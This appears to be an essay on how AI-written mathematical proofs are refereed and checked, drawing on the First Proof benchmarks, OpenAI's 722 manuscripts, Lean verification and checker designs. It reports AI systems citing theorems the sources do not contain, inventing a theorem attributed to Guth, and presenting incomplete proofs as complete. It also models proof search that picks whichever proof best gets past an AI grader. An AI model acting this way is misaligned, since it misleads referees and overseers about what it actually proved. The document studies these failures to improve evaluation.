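Marking thousands of proofs by hand is slow, so developers often use AI models as graders. The automatic grader for IMO-Bench proofs gives marks that correlate closely with those of experts (0.93 to 0.96). This does not mean that the marks are the same, since a grader who added a point to every expert mark would have a perfect correlation. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) warns that the IMO-Bench grader can be less accurate on proofs written by AI.

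*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models that submitted proofs for all six problems of the 2026 IMO. The official graders gave full marks to four of the proofs and one point each to the other two, for Problems 3 and 6, for a total of 30 out of 42. The system's own checker and a separate jury of AI models had both given those two proofs more credit.

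Searching for a proof can make this kind of error more common. Suppose that an AI grader accepts 5 per cent of wrong proofs. If a system writes 50 wrong proofs of the same statement and submits one that the grader accepts, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92,

or 92 per cent, provided the grader's mistakes are independent. The proof that a person finally reads is then the one that was best at getting past the grader. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* treats a large difference between automatic and human marks as a possible sign of this problem. Its own system did not show one when medalists, problem writers and mathematicians marked the proofs without knowing where they came from.

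Human marking also needs preparation. *QEDBench* (2026) compared seven AI graders with human experts on university-level proofs. For this comparison, the experts repeatedly revised the marking scheme for each problem until it matched their own criteria.

### Research problems

Olympiad problems have known solutions and marking schemes, which research problems usually lack. *First Proof* (2026) therefore used ten questions from its organisers' research whose answers nobody had published. In February 2026 the organisers posted the questions, gave everyone a week to try them with AI, and then released the solutions.

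Nobody formally graded this first batch, and it is still unclear how well the systems did. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that the systems together solved at least six of the ten problems, and that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet. The mathematician Daniel Litt put the number at "maybe eight" in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, but said the systems had also produced thousands of pages of garbage. Some answers cited a published result as though it were stronger than it is. Others had a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation, where a reader was likely to miss it.

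Grading for the second batch was more like journal refereeing. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten new problems, each with an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages. They ran four AI systems themselves, with a limit of 24 hours and no human help. One system produced no solution to one problem for technical reasons, which left 39 solutions to grade. Thirty experts met at Harvard for two days in June, and two or three of them refereed each solution. That comes to about a day and a half of expert time per solution of at most 12 pages.

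The referees sorted the solutions into four categories. A solution was essentially flawless if any remaining disagreements were about style. It needed minor revisions if it had a few errors that were easy to correct, and major revisions if a flaw would take significant work to fix. Referees were to reject a solution if its strategy was not clearly salvageable.

Some referees asked how to distinguish minor revisions from major ones. The organisers told them to imagine a mathematician with the relevant knowledge fixing the gap. The gap was minor if the referee was so confident in the result that nobody would need to check the correction. Referees were to grade a correct and comprehensible proof no lower than "minor revisions", even if it was badly written or had poor citations.

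| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions fell into the top two categories, which counted as passing. These 17 covered seven of the ten problems, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this does not mean any one system scored 70 per cent. Momus did much worse than the others, perhaps partly because technical faults corrupted some of its runs.

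The referees seem to have agreed well. The editors' summaries mention no solution that one referee would have passed and another failed. The most serious disagreement was over whether to reject ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8 or ask for major revisions. By contrast, the mathematicians in the eye-tracking study split six to six over a short calculus argument. The rule about minor gaps probably helped, since it set the standard for referees to apply. The referees were also in the same building and could ask each other mathematical questions, so their verdicts were not fully independent.

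The solutions had animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, to hide which system had written them. The referees still knew that the author was an AI system, so the results cannot show whether they would have been more patient with a colleague. In at least one case, they spent a long time trying to fill a gap themselves. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8 relied on a "fact" that it attributed to the literature, but one citation covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees concluded that the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, and the editors rejected the solution.

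### What the referees filled in

Referees still had to fill in gaps in the proofs that passed. One referee stopped at an unclear step in UCLA's solution to Problem 2 and later realised that it followed immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. UCLA's solution to Problem 7 used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. The referees guessed what it meant, and the argument was correct on that reading. A referee wrote that every claim in ChatGPT's solution to Problem 6 was true and took at most "a bit of looking back in the text" to justify.

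These gaps are ordinary in mathematical writing, and experts filled them as they do for human authors. Under the rule for minor revisions, graders consider only whether a reader could fill the gaps, so their verdict would be the same whether the system had worked out the linear algebra formula or just written down a plausible next line. First Proof has published the systems' logs, so it might be possible to tell which happened in some cases.

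Partway through its solution to Problem 1, ProofCouncil summarized the strategy for the rest of the proof in a way that a referee called "at best misleading" and possibly false. The technical details were all correct and none of them depended on the summary, but someone who read the proof only for its overall plan would have misunderstood how it worked.

### Where the failed proofs broke down

Abouzaid and colleagues noticed that the systems often wrote out routine steps in great detail and skimmed over the hardest ones. Sometimes the support given for a key claim was an appeal to "standard arguments" or a citation of papers that did not contain the claim.

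An elementary example shows why the detail is misleading. Suppose someone wants to prove that every whole number greater than 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from the order. They carefully show that a factorisation exists by splitting any number that is not prime into two smaller factors and repeating this until only primes are left. They then write that uniqueness follows by standard arguments.

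Everything on the page is correct, but it would be just as correct in a world that contained only even numbers. There, a "prime" would be an even number that is not a product of two even numbers, such as 2, 6 or 18. The same argument shows that every even number has a factorisation into such primes. Yet

36 = 6 × 6 = 2 × 18,

so uniqueness fails. All the difficulty is therefore in the part that the author left out. (For ordinary whole numbers, the missing ingredient is Euclid's lemma.)

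ChatGPT's solution to Problem 8 had this defect. It was clearly written and covered easy material at length, but it dealt with the crucial step in one vague paragraph that appealed to insufficient standard arguments and to important but irrelevant books and papers. The referees all agreed to reject it.

**Misattributed theorems.** Problem 3 shows how a whole proof can depend on a false citation. Suppose we have non-negative weights that add up to 1. For each weight, we toss a coin that lands heads with probability p, then add up the weights whose coins landed heads. The total is p on average. The problem is to find every p for which the total is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are.

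Much of the problem takes only a few lines.

1. If p = 1/2, swapping heads and tails changes a total of T into 1 − T. The total is therefore at least 1/2 at least half of the time.
2. If p is between 1/2 and 1, take two weights of 1/2. The total reaches p only if both coins land heads, which has probability p², and this is less than p.
3. If p is between 1/3 and 1/2, take three weights of 1/3. At least two coins must land heads, which has probability 3p² − 2p³. This is also less than p.
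4. If p = 1/k for a whole number k, paint each weight at random in one of k colours. The weights add up to 1, so at least one colour has a total of 1/k or more. By symmetry, any particular colour does so with probability at least 1/k, and the weights of that colour are a random selection just like the heads.

The other values of p below 1/3 are much harder. The people who posed the problem could prove the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, by connecting it to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture about sums of real numbers. They suspect that proving it for every p up to 1/3 may be about as hard as proving the full conjecture, which has been open for almost 40 years.

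UCLA's system and ChatGPT both produced proofs for the whole range up to 1/3. Each proof relied on two lemmas attributed to published work, but the cited sources did not seem to contain any of them. The referees found a counterexample to one of UCLA's lemmas, and a slightly weaker version of one of ChatGPT's lemmas would have settled a form of another open conjecture. The rest of ChatGPT's argument seemed correct, so a reader who trusted the citations would have found nothing to object to. ProofCouncil's solution passed, though it proved the inequality only for p = 1/k and for a new family, p = 2/k with k at least 6, and gave counterexamples above 1/3.

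The most blatant case was ChatGPT's solution to Problem 4, a geometry question by Larry Guth. It quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem, attributed it to one of Guth's own papers, and deduced the result from it. The paper contains no such theorem. All three referees noticed this. Checking only whether each line followed from earlier ones would have missed it, because the deduction itself was valid.

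Momus also proved the case p = 1/k in Problem 3, but then wrongly asserted that these values and 0 are the only ones that always work. ProofCouncil's new family includes 2/7, which is not of the form 1/k. The mistake is understandable, since 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 all work and every other value above 1/3 fails.

In Problem 5, the systems had to decide whether a certain random process has at most one invariant measure, meaning a probability distribution that stays the same as the process runs. ChatGPT cited a theorem as though it held from every starting point, but it holds only from *almost* every starting point, which allows exceptions with total probability zero.

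Whether a condition holds from every starting point or only from almost every one can decide whether there is a single invariant distribution. Suppose a point on the line from 0 to 1 stays at 0 forever if it is exactly there, and jumps to a uniformly random position from anywhere else. The uniform distribution is invariant, because a uniformly random point has zero chance of starting exactly at 0. But staying at 0 forever is invariant too, so there is more than one invariant distribution, even though the next position is uniformly random from almost every starting point. If it were uniformly random from *every* starting point, there would be only one.

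ChatGPT called the stronger property the "key point" and then derived it from the misquoted theorem. The editors thought a non-expert would find this error hard to pinpoint.

**A missing case.** An argument that p² − 1 is a multiple of 24 for every prime p might run as follows. Since p is odd, p − 1 and p + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so their product is a multiple of 8. One of p − 1, p and p + 1 is a multiple of 3, and it is not p. Therefore p² − 1 = (p − 1)(p + 1) is a multiple of both 8 and 3, and so of 24. This argument overlooks p = 2, which is even, and p = 3, which is a multiple of 3. The claim fails for both, since 2² − 1 = 3 and 3² − 1 = 8.

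Anyone could repair this proof by adding "greater than 3". Momus left out much more in Problem 6. It divided the proof into cases, solved an easy one, made no progress on the main difficulty, and finished with an unjustified claim.

Some AI-written proofs solved the wrong problem. In Problem 4, UCLA's system proved a different, weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. In Problem 10, Momus invented a definition of a central concept and justified it by citing a paper that predates the general concept. Proofs like these can be internally consistent, so a reader has to compare the statement proved with the one in the question.

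Some errors were much easier to catch. Problem 4 compares the side lengths of two four-dimensional boxes, and Momus began its solution with two false inequalities. Enlarging both boxes by a factor of c multiplies the left side of each inequality by c⁴ and the right side by c⁵. No such inequality can hold at every scale, so a referee could reject both without following Momus's derivation.

Four of the 22 failed solutions were presented as only partial. A fifth was described as partial at the beginning but then read mostly like a complete proof. A disclosed gap takes up little of the referee's time, because the text shows where the argument stops. ProofCouncil's failed solution to Problem 4 made clear that it did not establish the main result, and the referees could still credit it with real progress. ChatGPT's solution to Problem 5, however, was presented as complete and unconditional.

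### Proving the wrong answer

Four of the ten problems were yes-or-no questions, so a system had to choose what to prove. Momus chose wrongly twice. Problem 1 asked whether a mathematical structure with certain properties exists. It does, but Momus tried to prove that it does not. Momus added an unnecessary hypothesis and spent most of the proof verifying that hypothesis. It also tried to prove a false statement in Problem 8. The referees knew the right answer to both problems in advance, which makes a wrong proof much easier to reject.

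All four systems answered Problem 7 correctly, although its conjecture was false and tempting to believe. The question was whether a certain space is contractible, meaning that it can be shrunk continuously to a point. The people who wrote the problem had taken about an hour to prove that the space is 1-connected, a first step towards proving it contractible. They spent another two or three hours trying to prove the next step, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. Trying to prove a false statement is a normal part of research, but unlike Momus, the problem's writers stopped when they could not make the proof work.

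These questions did not suggest which answer was right. A problem that began "prove that" and ended with a false statement would instead test whether a system would reject what it had been told. In all the First Proof problems that began this way, the statement was true, so the results give little evidence of how the systems would have handled a false one.

### Penalties for wrong proofs

In October 2026 the organisers tested five newer systems on ten more problems, whose human solutions were up to 12 pages long. Thirty referees again read the systems' solutions without knowing which system had written each one. This time they scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026), which makes it easier to tell a mathematical gap from a missing reference. The earlier "minor revisions" category had combined the two.

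First Proof (2026) scored correctness from −1 to 1 and counted a score of at least 0.5 as correct. It introduced the negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. If a correct proof earned 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0, a submitted proof with probability q of being correct would earn q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average. A system should therefore submit a proof only if it is more likely than not to be correct.

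| System | Base model | Problems solved (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

The scores are from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Siege submitted five proofs, three of them correct, and declined to submit anything for five other problems. A ranking by problems solved does not distinguish between submitting nothing and submitting an incorrect proof. Humanize, the only system built on a model whose weights anyone can download, submitted proofs with major errors every time.

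At least one system solved each problem, and the best ones had improved a lot since June. OpenAI's model solved seven problems, up from five, and its cost for all ten fell from $117 to $36. The writing improved less. The referees gave about a third of ProofCouncil's solutions negative scores for exposition, even though nine of the ten were correct. They judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A correct proof with bad citations takes longer to check, because the referee must find out whether each borrowed result exists.

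*Continual Graph Memory* also describes a simpler kind of marking. Its team ran their own system on the same ten problems and had another language model compare the results with the published answers. They note that this compares only the statements and does not review the proofs. In Problem 8 of the second batch, for instance, anyone who answered "yes" would have passed, although none of the four systems had a proof that the referees would accept.

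### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, while the third batch was under way, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open problems, far more proofs than 30 referees could read in two days. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that it counted 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases.

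OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, a day after releasing 722. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

A single sign can easily do this much damage. For example, n⁴ + n² + 1 is never prime when n is greater than 1, because it is a difference of two squares:

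n⁴ + n² + 1 = (n² + 1)² − n² = (n² + n + 1)(n² − n + 1).

Suppose that someone tries the same method on n⁴ − n² + 1. The correct identity is

n⁴ − n² + 1 = (n² − 1)² + n²,

but they write a minus sign before the last n². They then factor the difference of squares as (n² + n − 1)(n² − n − 1) and conclude that the number is never prime when n is at least 3. The factoring is right and so is the conclusion drawn from it, but n = 3 gives 73, which is prime. Any later paper that used this result would fail too, even if its own reasoning was perfect.

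金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The changes included repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying hypotheses and fixing an outdated citation. A spokesperson said the company would try to correct errors promptly and withdraw papers it could not repair.

Together, the withdrawals and revisions affected 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4 per cent. This figure is not an estimate of the error rate, because experts had barely begun to read the manuscripts. Refereeing all 722 at the rate of the second First Proof batch would take about 1,100 days of expert time, and more if the manuscripts are longer than 12 pages. OpenAI cautioned that results without a formal proof may contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

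Mathematicians' first reactions were mostly about the ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had thought of one result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite techniques, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another field, in the solutions to two very different problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative". An expert can judge a proof's ideas from an overview reading in one evening, and that judgement is good evidence that the proof has a sensible plan but much weaker evidence that every sign is right.

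### What the accompanying code proved

About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). None of the three withdrawn manuscripts did. If the code states and proves a theorem, readers can trust the theorem without checking the written steps, as long as they check that the formal statement is the right one. Leech and colleagues noted in October that nobody had yet confirmed that the collection's formal statements were right.

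A month later Xena reported, in a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, about 13 per cent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of the papers gives a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Xena considers impressive but which is not the full conjecture. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the papers, so anyone who assumed that accepted Lean code covered the result in a paper's title was going beyond what OpenAI had claimed.

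The same question arose in December, when OpenAI posted six manuscripts and a Lean proof about the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is also equivalent to the ordinary sphere for the purposes of calculus. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The manuscripts also include an argument that there are infinitely many counterexamples, and readers still have to check that written proof.

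Checking a proof also cannot show how the model arrived at a step. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the October proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. For the others, a mathematician can establish the theorem by filling a gap, but has almost nothing besides the finished text to judge whether the model had worked out the missing argument.

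## What expert gap-filling implies for judging AI-written proofs

First Proof's referees filled gaps in some AI-written proofs and then passed them, much as they would have for a colleague. A model arguably should get less benefit of the doubt than a colleague.

1. Readers accept many steps in a proof by supplying their own reasons for them.
2. This is safe when a fluent omission is a sign that the author has the missing steps.
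3. A model can write the same omission without having them.
4. A reader who accepts the step may therefore credit the model with the reader's own work.

Here, an author "has" the missing steps if they worked them out before leaving them out.

### What readers supply

Weber's recordings mostly support the first premise. The mathematicians gave their own reasons for many of the statements they accepted, though rarely a full sub-proof. But they accepted more than half of the statements in silence, and may have accepted some of these without filling any gap.

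A reader who fills a gap with a correct proof doesn't need evidence that the author had one, because the step is sound either way. The author's reliability matters when readers accept a step on weaker grounds, such as a few examples or a general sense that the claim is plausible.

### What an omission used to signal

In *Discussion* (Buzzard, Rute and colleagues, 2025), a thread on a forum for Lean users, the mathematician Emily Riehl says that there is more evidence for a human proof than appears in the paper. She thinks this explains why readers can often supply a missing argument, and why a theorem is often true even when its written proof contains a mistake. Terence Tao says in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that a terrible mathematician used to be a terrible mathematical writer too, and would emphasise the wrong things, but that AI "has broken that signal".

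Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, argue that papers have served as evidence of their authors' understanding, partly because of what the authors left unsaid. They also call this link between paper and understanding more a convention than an essential relationship. A human author can produce a paper by mechanical manipulation, checking every line but understanding little, and a reader can come to understand an AI-generated result deeply by studying it.

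Published errors further weaken the premise that an expert's fluent omissions are safe. John Walter, an expert writing for experts, made a false closure claim that stood for forty years in the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A fluent omission by such an author makes it more likely that the missing steps exist, but does not guarantee it.

Readers also learn whom to trust. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) points out that mathematicians develop a sense of how reliable human-written papers are, even though these often contain gaps and errors. They have had much less time to do this for a model that came out last month.

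### Omissions with nothing behind them

The First Proof referees found appeals to "standard arguments" that did not settle the step in question, and citations to papers that did not contain the cited theorems. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that a coherent-looking proof can hide a false lemma, a missing hypothesis or a subtle error with "for all" and "there exists". It adds that a person could make the same mistakes.

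Such mistakes are less familiar when they come with an expert's vocabulary. After the first batch of First Proof, Mohammed Abouzaid told Scientific American that some of the errors were ones he would hardly expect from anybody who understood the terminology. People take years to learn to write like specialists, and they usually learn some of the mathematics along the way. A reader who takes specialist language as a sign of mathematical understanding will therefore overestimate some AI-written proofs.

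Models may also leave out different things than people do. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI-written proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* with those in a classic English translation. In their choice of earlier results to cite, AI runs were nearly twice as similar to each other as they were to Euclid. Although the finding is about citations rather than gaps, it is a reason to doubt that habits readers learned from human proofs will transfer perfectly to AI-written ones.

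The third premise is therefore true as stated, since it requires only that a model *can* write an empty omission. It doesn't cover how often models do so, which is changing quickly. The best system in First Proof's October test solved nine problems out of ten.

### Credit for the theorem and credit for the model

A proof still establishes its theorem once its gaps are correctly filled, and that is enough for someone who only wants to use the theorem. The argument is about how much credit the model deserves, which matters to someone who wants to know what the model can do.

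Suppose two systems write the same proof, word for word, and it leaves a lemma unproved. The first system proved the lemma in its working, while the second wrote it as a plausible next line without proving it. A referee who proves the lemma has established the theorem in both cases, and would have to give both texts the same mark. But if a similar lemma is false in the next problem, the first system is more likely to notice.

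A benchmark could mark the two questions separately if referees wrote down everything they supplied. One mark would be for whether the text and the referee's additions together prove the theorem, and the other for whether those additions were routine or required an idea that the text did not contain. First Proof's rule for minor revisions is closer to the first mark than the second, because it depends on whether a knowledgeable mathematician could confidently fix the gap.

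Even the second mark would measure the text more than the system that wrote it. The system may never have worked out a routine step that a reader adds, and it may have left out an idea it had found.

### A calculation with invented figures

This section has so far considered readers who fill gaps correctly. But a reader may accept a false theorem if they wrongly believe they have filled a gap that cannot be filled. The figures below are invented and only illustrate how much the author's reliability can matter.

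Suppose that a share r of an author's omitted steps are sound. Readers manage to fill a sound one with probability 0.95, and wrongly convince themselves that they have filled an unsound one with probability 0.2. The probability that a filled step is unsound is then

0.2(1 − r) / (0.2(1 − r) + 0.95r).

The table compares a careful author with a less reliable one, for proofs with 20 omitted steps that are independent of one another.

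| | r = 0.99 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a filled step is unsound | 0.2% | 5% |
| Chance that all 20 steps are sound, if the reader filled them all | 96% | 36% |
| Chance that the reader fills all 20 | 31% | 1% |

The reader is equally skilled in both columns. Someone who has spent a career reading the first author could reasonably conclude that a proof is almost always right if they can fill all its gaps. If they applied that rule to the second author, most of the proofs they accepted would be wrong.

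The last row is somewhat reassuring, because the second author's proofs rarely pass. But a model can write a hundred proofs in an afternoon, and on average about one of them would pass.

Strict marking can also reject sound proofs. Suppose a proof omits 20 steps, all of them sound, and a reader has an independent 95 per cent chance of filling each gap. A reader who rejects a proof whenever they cannot fill a gap would reject 64 per cent of such proofs, since 0.95²⁰ is about 0.36. Referees avoid this by asking the author about the step.

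Experts are good at catching plainly false claims. All twenty mathematicians in the think-aloud and eye-tracking studies rejected a false claim about prime factors. If readers wrongly filled only 1 per cent of unsound steps, the 36 per cent in the table would rise to 95 per cent, and the argument would lose most of its force. But the prime-factor claim was elementary, and one small example refutes it. A misquoted theorem in a specialised field can't be checked that quickly, and the studies of mathematicians give no error rate for gaps of that kind.

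The steps in a real proof are not independent. Suppose one in five of the second author's proofs consists entirely of unsound steps and the rest are perfect. The author's r is still 0.8, but a reader would almost never fill all 20 steps of a bad proof, so nearly every proof that passed would be sound. It may be more realistic to suppose that half of all proofs are perfect and the other half have exactly one unsound step. About 17 per cent of the proofs that passed would then be flawed.

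Readers' mistakes can also be related. Suppose each of two readers fills an unsound step 20 per cent of the time. If they err independently, both will do so only 4 per cent of the time, but if they believe the same false principle, the figure could still be 20 per cent. Their mistakes may also be most common at the hardest step, which the First Proof systems tended to skim over.

Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes a number theory paper that three leading AI systems reviewed over 12 rounds without finding an error. A checker called OSVerify, in which one agent proposes errors and another tests them, then found one while running on an older model. If each round had an independent 50% chance of catching the error, all 12 would miss it about once in 4,000 times. Liu helped develop this family of tools and chose the example, so it is weak evidence of how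 often this happens, but it shows that 12 reviews can give much less assurance than they seem to.

### Readers who distrust AI

Readers may not give AI-written text the trust that the second premise describes. Riehl wrote in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that she would never trust a language model to provide a proof she could not verify herself. In the Lean forum thread, she defended a proposal to require formal verification of AI-generated proofs, a standard she said was deliberately higher than the one for human proofs.

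Distrust helps if it makes readers check more carefully, but it can also make them give up on sound steps. Suppose a suspicious reader fills only 5 per cent of the unsound steps and only 80 per cent of the sound ones. For the less reliable author, the chance that a fully accepted proof is sound rises from 36 to 73 per cent. But the chance that a perfect proof is fully accepted falls from 36 to about 1 per cent.

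A reader must also know that AI wrote the text. Hadari and Koberda report that in September 2026 one of them gave a journal a quick opinion on a paper and came to suspect that AI had generated all of it. The author had disclosed using AI, but too vaguely to show how much. Tougher rules could make authors less open. In the forum thread, Timothy Chow predicts that people will lie about using a model if admitting it means months of work with a proof assistant, and Jason Rute recalls a PhD mathematician who hadn't disclosed that a key idea came from a model.

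### Ways to check what the author left out

Bastounis and colleagues use a short example to show what different checks can do. The claim is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The purported proof is that the polynomial equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², and that both factors are nonnegative for such x.

The claim is true but the proof is wrong. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and neither factor is negative when x ≥ −1. The proof squares x + 1 instead, leaving the factor x − 1, which is negative when x < 1. A reader who knows roughly how the argument should go could easily correct the error without noticing it.

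| Check | What it can expose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on what a proof may cite | Steps that rest on an unproved or invented result | Longer proofs, and someone must look up the citations |
| Asking for a step in more detail | A step that the author cannot justify even now | A reader's time for each step |
| Structured proof | Missing reasons at every level of detail | Much longer proofs |
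| Trying the argument on a false statement | An argument that never uses the crucial assumption | Finding a suitable false statement |
| AI graders | Possible errors for a person to confirm | Missed errors and false alarms |
| Formal proof | Every gap in the formal version | Computing, and a person must check the statement |

### Rules on what a proof may cite

Weber's mathematicians disagreed about the jump to "3 divides n" because nobody had told them what the student could take for granted. Graders of AI-written proofs can settle this in advance. *The Open Proof Corpus* told its graders to take off at most a point or so out of seven for skipping a step that follows with little work, but to give a very poor grade if the proof called a nontrivial step trivial. A proof could cite any theorem that had a Wikipedia article and that a grader could immediately find online. The models were also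 told not to skip steps. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) gave an AI judge similar rules for deciding whether a proof was complete.

Such rules are easy to adopt, and under them a missing step can't be excused as a matter of style. But they don't stop a proof from citing a result too close to its own conclusion. Euclid's lemma has a Wikipedia article, so the citation rule alone would let a model use it to justify "3 divides n", even in an exercise whose point is to prove that step. Such an exercise needs to exclude the lemma by name.

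### Asking for a step in more detail

A reader can ask the author to expand any step. This exposes steps that the author cannot justify at all, as it did with Wiles. But a good answer may be a new argument, as it may be when an author replies to a referee. A model can write one within seconds, perhaps without access to the reasoning that produced the original proof.

Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rewrite the incorrect proof about x³ − x² − x + 1 in Lean. It returned a correct Lean proof with the right factorisation. Someone who saw only the Lean proof might conclude that the original argument was correct.

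One remedy is to require the expanded proof to follow the original argument. Sun (2026) built an AI checker on this principle, described in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*.

1. The checker divides the proof into steps and marks each one as open.
2. It rewrites an open step in finer detail, keeping the same reasoning, and lists what the step takes from the proof itself, from outside sources and from basic background knowledge.
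3. It marks the step as verified if the expansion is complete and every outside result has a proof or a precise citation.
4. It marks the step as flawed only if it can point to a definite error, and then checks again that the error is real.
5. It accepts the proof only if it has verified every step.

Sun tested the step-by-step checker on 21 research-level proofs that experts had already judged. It caught all 10 of the invalid proofs, while a model that read each proof as a whole caught 8. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since a checker that missed a quarter of invalid proofs would still catch all 10 about 6 per cent of the time.

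The checker also failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid proofs. One of these proofs relied, without saying so, on a certain kind of group being linear, meaning that its elements can be written as matrices. Experts in the field take this for granted, but the checker did not assume it. A human expert would have correctly filled the gap without noticing it.

Expanding every step takes people a lot of work, but a small random sample can easily miss a flaw. If one of 20 omitted steps is unsound, asking about five chosen at random will find it only a quarter of the time. It makes more sense to ask about the steps where the main difficulty must lie, as experienced referees do.

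Saved records of the model's work could show whether it had produced the argument earlier. In the forum thread, Eric Vergo notes that a model working with Lean leaves a record of its failed attempts and changes of strategy, and Tao suggests that people share more of their prompts and conversations. Chow replies that recording every dead end can make a proof harder to understand. That is a good reason to keep the record out of the paper, but it can still be saved separately.

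### Structured proofs

Lamport, the computer scientist who estimated how often published papers contain errors, has long argued for writing proofs as a hierarchy of numbered steps. Each step is a precise statement with its own proof, which may consist of smaller steps, and the author lists the earlier steps and assumptions that each one uses. Readers can stop at the top level for an overview or read down to whatever level of detail they need. In this format, the wrong proof about the polynomial would look like this:

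1. x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)². *Proof:* multiply out the right-hand side.
2. x − 1 ≥ 0. *Proof:* by the assumption that x ≥ −1.
3. (x + 1)² ≥ 0. *Proof:* it is a square.
4. The polynomial is never negative. *Proof:* by steps 1, 2 and 3.

The errors are much easier to see here than in the original version, where the phrase "both factors are nonnegative" covered steps 2 and 3 together. Multiplying out the right-hand side in step 1 gives x³ + x² − x − 1, which is a different polynomial, and step 2 does not follow from its stated reason.

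In *How to Write a Proof*, Lamport describes rereading a proof of the Schroeder–Bernstein theorem (a basic result about comparing infinite sets) in a well-known topology textbook. He remembered that the proof was wrong, but it seemed obviously correct when he reread it. He found the error within minutes of starting to rewrite it as a structured proof.

The main drawback of hierarchical proofs is their length, which matters less when a model writes them. *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (2025) uses language models to write such proofs in TLA+, a formal language that Lamport invented. Each claim is broken into smaller ones until automatic provers can check everything. *ProofGap* (2026) applies a similar idea to single steps. It turns a step from a written solution in mathematical analysis into a small formal problem that states the goal and the assumptions available at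 that point.

A structured proof written in ordinary language is easier to check, but a model can still give a plausible but false reason for any step. Such a proof also shows only that the author could eventually supply the details, not that they had them when they wrote a shorter version.

### Trying the argument on a false statement

Another check uses the polynomial in step 1 of the structured version. The purported proof would apply, word for word, to the claim that x³ + x² − x − 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and its factorisation would then be correct. But this claim is false, since the polynomial equals −1 at x = 0. The proof therefore cannot be right as written, even though the original claim is true.

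A reader can try this by weakening an assumption until the theorem fails and then looking for the line that fails with it. If no line fails, either the argument is wrong or the crucial ingredient is in a gap, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two. For example, the step from "3 divides n²" to "3 divides n" reads just as well with 4 in place of 3, which makes it false, even if its author was thinking of Euclid's lemma. But the reader still learns which gap to ask about.

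Researchers can also give the false version to the model. In a similar test, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) removed steps from 200 short proofs about equations, on average slightly more than half of each proof, and asked models to restore them. Some gaps could not be filled correctly, and for those the right response was an empty list. A program could check the answers, so the scores did not depend on how charitably someone read them. If a model fills possible and impossible gaps with equal confidence, readers have no reason to trust it when it omits steps.

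### AI graders

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap models with public weights did as well as leading models on pass/fail decisions on proofs, at 1 to 10 per cent of the cost. But AI graders, like human experts, fill gaps in the proofs they read.

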